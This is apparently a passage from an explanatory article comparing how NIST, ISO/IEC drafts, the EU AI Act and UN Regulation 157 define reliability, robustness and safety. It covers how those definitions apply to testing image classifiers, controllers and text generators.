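Medical regulators also start with a particular use, but rely more on experts. According to NIST's 2021 draft, the US Food and Drug Administration convenes panels to set safety standards for innovative devices. The verdict on a product is either "safe" or "not safe", but the standard can change because it depends on the state of the art and on what society expects.

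The table shows how each text fills the blanks.

| Text | Function | Conditions | Period | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability in TS 5723, as NIST uses it | Left open | Expected use | Left open, up to the whole lifetime | Left open |
| Robustness in the ISO/IEC 25059 draft | Correct results | "Any circumstances" | None | A degree, with no scale |
| Robustness in the ISO/IEC 24029-3 draft | The network's usual task | The developer describes them | Repeated checks | Several methods, with the threshold left open |
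| Article 15 of the AI Act | The use the provider intends | Normal and adverse | The whole life cycle | An "appropriate" level |
| UN Regulation No. 157, for cut-ins | Avoid a collision | Type of road, speed and warning time | Each cut-in | Pass or fail |

### Three systems to test

Image classifiers fit the standards best. ISO/IEC standards define stability as unchanged output under specified perturbations, which researchers call local robustness. Once someone has specified the perturbations, a tester can measure stability. A stable answer can still be wrong, so the tester also has to check ordinary accuracy.

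Stability in this sense is the wrong requirement for a controller, because a balancing machine that sends its motors the same command at every tilt will fall over. The 24029-3 draft includes a more suitable property, reachability, which is whether a system under a network's control can get into a given set of states. Proving that the system can't reach any state outside the safe set proves that it is safe. Sampling can't prove this. ISO/IEC warn that it may miss the sequences of actions that lead to unsafe states, and would limit it to networks with few enough outputs to cover the possible sequences properly.

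Huang's definition of a reliable controller is closer to what the standards call safety than to what they call reliability. TS 5723, as quoted by NIST, defines a system as safe if it does not, under defined conditions, lead to a state that endangers people, property or the environment. An engineer can turn this into a safe set. Unlike TS 5723's definition of reliability, its definition of safety doesn't require the system to do its job.

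These definitions fit text generators worst. Testing whether the output stays the same makes little sense for a model whose replies vary anyway. The draft's examples for text, such as adding typing errors or a web address, suit a program that labels reviews as positive or negative. Measuring the drop in performance works for rules that a program can check, such as a word limit, but a small drop doesn't mean that the model usually obeys the rule. The texts describe compliance only in general phrases such as "as required" and "correct results", which give a tester no way to check whether a reply is polite or follows a refund policy.

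More specific documents are in development. In July 2026, Luxembourg's quality portal, Portail Qualité, published *AI Act and Standardization*, a list of the main AI standards. It includes two ISO/IEC projects that will give guidance on generative AI, one on the quality of its output and one on its risks. The list includes no standard specifically for agents. NIST has proposed a general standard for testing AI systems, which would help practitioners design their own tests rather than prescribe methods.

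By October 2026, the European Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. It refers their developers to a code of practice instead. According to the European Parliament briefing, developers would be presumed to comply with the law only if they followed a harmonised standard.
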